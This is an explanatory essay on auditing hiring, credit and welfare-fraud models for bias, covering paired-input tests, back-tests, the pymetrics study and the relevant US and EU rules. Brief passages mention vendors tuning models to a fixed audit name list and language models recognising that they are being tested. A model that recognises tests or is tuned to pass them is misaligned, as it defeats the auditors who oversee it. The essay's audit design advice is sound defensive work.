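DWP's labels come from officials, who might refuse a request just because a model had flagged it. To prevent this, DWP does not tell them the risk score or that the model made the referral, and it mixes in a random sample that includes low-risk requests. Officials refused flagged requests 2.9 times as often as randomly sampled ones. Without such precautions, a model can seem accurate because people agree with it. Feng and colleagues give the example of hospitals that are more likely to readmit emergency patients whom a model previously rated high-risk.

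When staff overrule a model, they also affect the labels used to test and retrain it. Suppose a lender's model approves 1,000 people with an average risk of 12%, and loan officers turn down 100 of them, including 40 who would have defaulted. Of the other 900, 80 default, or about 9%. A back-test on those loans suggests that the model overstates risk, and retraining on them would lower its predictions. The lender would then depend on its officers to catch similar applicants every time. Logging each override lets the auditor analyse these cases separately.

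Paired-input tests become less informative once developers train on them. Adding the audit's pairs to the training data, with equal outcomes for both members, may be a sensible fix, but the auditor then needs different pairs to check whether it worked. A fixed list of names has the same weakness. If a vendor adjusts its model until every name on the list gets equal treatment, the next audit will find no gap even if other names still produce one. The auditor should draw new names for each test and keep some that the vendor never sees. A gap of zero on the old names and two points on the new ones would be strong evidence that the vendor tuned the model to the old names.

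Language models can also recognise a test, as OpenAI found when it replayed users' conversations. Pairs based on recent real applications and sent through the normal system are harder to recognise than a standard set of invented ones. The lender should mark these pairs in its log so that they don't enter the drift measures or the training data as real applicants, but it should keep the mark out of the input so that the model can't see it.

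### Reading the two results together

The table assumes that the auditor runs the back-test separately for each group.

| Paired-input test | Back-test | What it suggests | Check that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | No sign of direct use of the characteristic or of inaccurate predictions, but proxies or a biased label could still cause unfairness | Repeat the back-test with a different label and with randomly approved applicants |
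| Pass | Fail | Drift, faulty data, a misleading proxy or an effect of the predictions themselves | Find which inputs and groups have the errors, then compare people with similar scores who got different treatment |
| Fail | Pass | The model uses the characteristic in a way that matches the recorded outcomes | Test against a label that is less open to bias; even if the difference is real, using it may be unlawful |
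| Fail | Fail | The characteristic distorts the predictions, or a recent change broke something | Run the previous version on the same pairs and the same past cases |

The DWP model's results for nationality belong in the first row. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, examined confidential information about the model and reported in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in it. Changing only a claimant's nationality should therefore make no difference to the score. Officials also refused flagged requests from UK and non-UK nationals at about the same rate. Yet the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. This could reflect a real difference in fraudulent requests, or it could mean that the model misses more fraud among UK nationals. DWP could investigate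 by comparing refusal rates for the two groups among the low-risk requests in its random sample.

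## Who can run the tests and what the rules require

What an audit can find depends a good deal on who carries it out. DWP can compare refusal rates for UK and non-UK nationals because it holds the scores, the decisions and a random sample of requests. An outside researcher who suspected the model of bias could not make this comparison without the department's help.

### What each test needs

For a paired-input test, the auditor only has to send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The auditor doesn't need to know anyone's real race or sex, because the auditor chooses which race or sex each input suggests. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot this way, as Gao and colleagues did with fourteen language models. But to test a company's product, the auditor also needs the company's prompt and threshold, and preferably some of the applications it has received.

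A back-test needs logged predictions and outcomes, but the auditor doesn't need access to the model except to replay old cases. To compare real groups, the auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. A causal counterfactual test requires the ability to query the model, data on group membership, and enough information about people's lives to estimate what their group membership affected.

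Group membership is often the hardest information to get. American lenders generally may not ask for an applicant's race except on mortgage applications, so auditors often guess it from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of 1,000 people in group A and 50% of 1,000 in group B, and the auditor's method puts 20% of each group in the other one. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions, the measured approval rates are 66% and 54%. The measured impact ratio is then 0.82 instead of 0.71, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

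In the EU, a provider of a high-risk AI system may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias only when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough (*Art. 4a AI Act*, ai-act-law.eu).

The table shows what different auditors can usually get.

| | Queries | Logged predictions | Outcomes | Group membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or vendor | Yes | If it runs the model for its clients | Seldom | Sometimes |
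| Deploying firm | Yes, within its contract | Yes | Yes, for people it selected | Often for employers, seldom for lenders |
| Regulator | If the firm must cooperate | If the firm must cooperate | If the firm must cooperate | Only what the firm has |
| Outside researcher | For public chatbots | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |

Neither a hiring vendor nor an employer can run a full back-test alone. The vendor may see the scores of applicants to a hundred employers without learning who did well in the job, and each employer sees the performance of only its own recruits.

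Regulators can ask for more, and some have started to, though they can examine only the logs that a bank has kept. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June, American examiners were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and documents that examiners may use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

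### Four million job applications

Outside researchers seldom get a vendor's records. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had an unusual agreement with pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. Pymetrics gave them 4,197,168 applications that 3.4 million people had sent to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company could not edit or veto the research.

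Applicants to these positions play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish between at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and random people from the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5, about 58% of applications on average. Employers probably reject most of the others without reviewing them, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

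A paired-input test would have been of little use here. The models' inputs are records of how people played the games, so they contain no name or race to change. The researchers could compare groups only because about 40% of applicants had stated their race.

They first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had done in an earlier study, then examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The table gives both results, with the pooled ratios and position counts calculated from the published percentages.

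| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) |

The pooled figures pass the four-fifths rule, but Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, or 25.9% of their total, to the 82 positions with adverse impact against them. If the models for the affected positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most favoured one, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

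Pooling can hide such gaps because they point in different directions. Suppose one model recommends 40% of Black and 60% of White applicants, another does the reverse, and each receives the same number of applications from both groups. Each model has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1. In the Berkeley admissions figures, pooling had the opposite effect and created a gap that hardly existed within departments. The right level of analysis is the one at which somebody makes the decision, which in hiring is normally the position. Each job is also assessed separately under American employment guidelines.

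Testing each position separately makes adverse impact harder to detect, because many positions have few applicants. If a model recommends 60% of 50 White applicants and 45% of 50 Black applicants, the ratio of the rates is 0.75, but the difference is only 1.5 standard errors and does not count as significant. With 100 applicants in each group, the same rates would differ by 2.1 standard errors. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a regulator deciding whom to investigate may care as much about the larger number.

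The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from every model before release. The study does not establish why, but real applicants may have differed from the people in the company's tests.

### What the pymetrics data cannot show

The main weakness is missing data on race. About 60% of applicants didn't state their race, and the researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants did. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact. The figures probably do understate the number of applications affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

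The data also contain no measure of job performance, so nobody can use them to back-test the models. A gap in recommendations might reflect a poor model, a biased choice of exemplary employees or a real difference in how well applicants suited the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not settle whether the employer broke the law. The researchers did not know how employers used the recommendations, or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with smaller gaps.

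Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, goes further than the paper. It says the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not measure how the same employers would have chosen without them. It also describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, when it is a share of their applications. Of Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

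### Replaying applicants through 495 models

Because one vendor served many employers, the researchers could also check whether the same people were rejected everywhere they applied. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average in the data, the figure would be about 3%. The researchers' own comparison used each position's rejection rate. They found more people rejected everywhere than chance would produce, regardless of how many positions people had applied to.

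The researchers then tested what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same record of play, so the company could run stored records through models that had never scored those applicants. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them on 495 models. This counterfactual test was unusual because it changed the job rather than the applicant.

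Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of the 495 models. But nobody applies for every job, and these applicants had faced an average of only 1.23 models. The researchers therefore limited each person to a more plausible set, averaging 145 models, that shared at least one applicant with a model the person had actually faced. People would have to apply to 25 models from their set to bring the chance of failing with all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

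The researchers attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor, and they support this by showing that rejections in Kline and colleagues' experiment were close to independent. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their fictitious applicants about equally attractive to employers, so there was little reason for one of them to fail everywhere. Real applicants differ, and employers that don't share a vendor might still turn down the same weak candidates. Measures of applicants' ability would help separate the two explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they have none.

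### American bank guidance

Banks face the rules that come closest to requiring back-tests. The Basel framework makes back-tests compulsory for trading models. For most other models, American banks long followed 2011 guidance called SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with revised guidance, SR 26-2.

SR 26-2, a guidance document from US bank regulators, lists back-testing as a form of "outcomes analysis", but its section on validation does not include counterfactual tests or comparisons between groups. The guidance also says banks should monitor models they buy, even if the vendor withholds the code and data. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach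 of the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and agents, so it would cover the credit model of the lender in the last section but not the language model that feeds it. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), where it also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. According to the notice, a public request for information about banks' use of AI would follow "in the near future". The request was still pending when Law360 covered a later OCC report in *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, and it does not appear to have been published by early December.

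The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, gives the agency's examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new term for AI in general, taken from an executive order.) The framework covers credit decisions among other uses, and the OCC suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that examiners may consider rare, serious failures as well as average performance, but that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

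The lighter approach is disputed. The American Bankers Association welcomed it, saying it makes room for innovation. The American Banker article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old guidance suited language models badly, but says that removing it without a replacement is risky. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although it was labeled guidance. Banks may therefore hesitate to treat the new guidance as optional.

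### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must also publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio and requires neither a counterfactual test nor a back-test. Because the audit compares results across groups without checking whether the tool picks good candidates, a tool that picked at random would do well.

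The law also permits the kind of pooling that hid the gaps at pymetrics. A vendor can give the auditor historical data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues say the city's worked example seems to merge all of that data. An audit that pooled their own data this way would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants.

For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 published audits and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that uses no such tool from one that uses one and ignores the law.

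In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that New York City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

### Discrimination law and the Workday case

Other American rules encourage testing indirectly. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's efforts to test for bias relevant when somebody sues. They also require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years, which is long enough for many back-tests. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but its law does not require an audit.

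Federal policy has moved the other way. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the CFPB and the Justice Department have since taken the steps described at the start. These changes weaken federal enforcement but do not repeal the Civil Rights Act, and people can still sue.

The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and got none. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software to screen people. In May 2025, the judge let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

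The case matters for auditing because a vendor that may be liable has a reason to test its own software instead of leaving that to its clients. A court can also order a company to hand over records that an outside researcher could only ask for.

### The European AI Act

The European Union classifies AI used in hiring and credit assessment as high-risk. Companies were due to meet the main requirements for these systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The 2027 date covers employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

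The start date for the monitoring duty is less clear. Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. White & Case say the delay applies only to Chapter III. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it still applies from August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III, so it is doubtful that a regulator could enforce the monitoring duty against a hiring or credit model before December 2027.

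Article 72 is broad enough to include back-tests, and the Act also requires providers to examine their data for bias, but it does not prescribe counterfactual tests or back-tests. Companies that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short. An employer that deleted its logs after six months could not check a prediction of recruits' first-year performance.

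### Should testing be compulsory?

One argument for compelling companies to give access is that they have little reason to let outsiders look for faults in their models. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race. They suggest that legislators consider a right of access for researchers, like the one the EU's Digital Services Act created for platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Access also matters because some problems can't be seen by any single employer. For example, only a vendor, or somebody with its data, can see that the same person has failed at ten companies.

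However, a fixed test can be a poor fit for some models. The Federal Reserve supports flexibility because a practice that works at one bank may be ineffective at another. A small firm may pay for an audit that has too few people in each group to show anything. A company might stop collecting data on race so that nobody can calculate a bad result. An employer that finds a low ratio cannot raise it by giving each race its own pass mark, because the Civil Rights Act prohibits this for employment tests.

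New York's experience partly supports the critics. The city requires a test, but few employers seem to take it, and a vendor can pass by pooling its results. But both faults come from how the city wrote the law. The city could require employers to declare every screening tool they use, including those they consider exempt, and to report results separately for each position with enough applicants.

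A duty to keep records may be easier to justify than a duty to run a particular test. Storing inputs, scores, versions and outcomes costs much less than an audit, and it lets a later auditor choose the test that fits the complaint. But the records would carry privacy risks, especially if they included race, so the law would have to limit who could see them and for how long.
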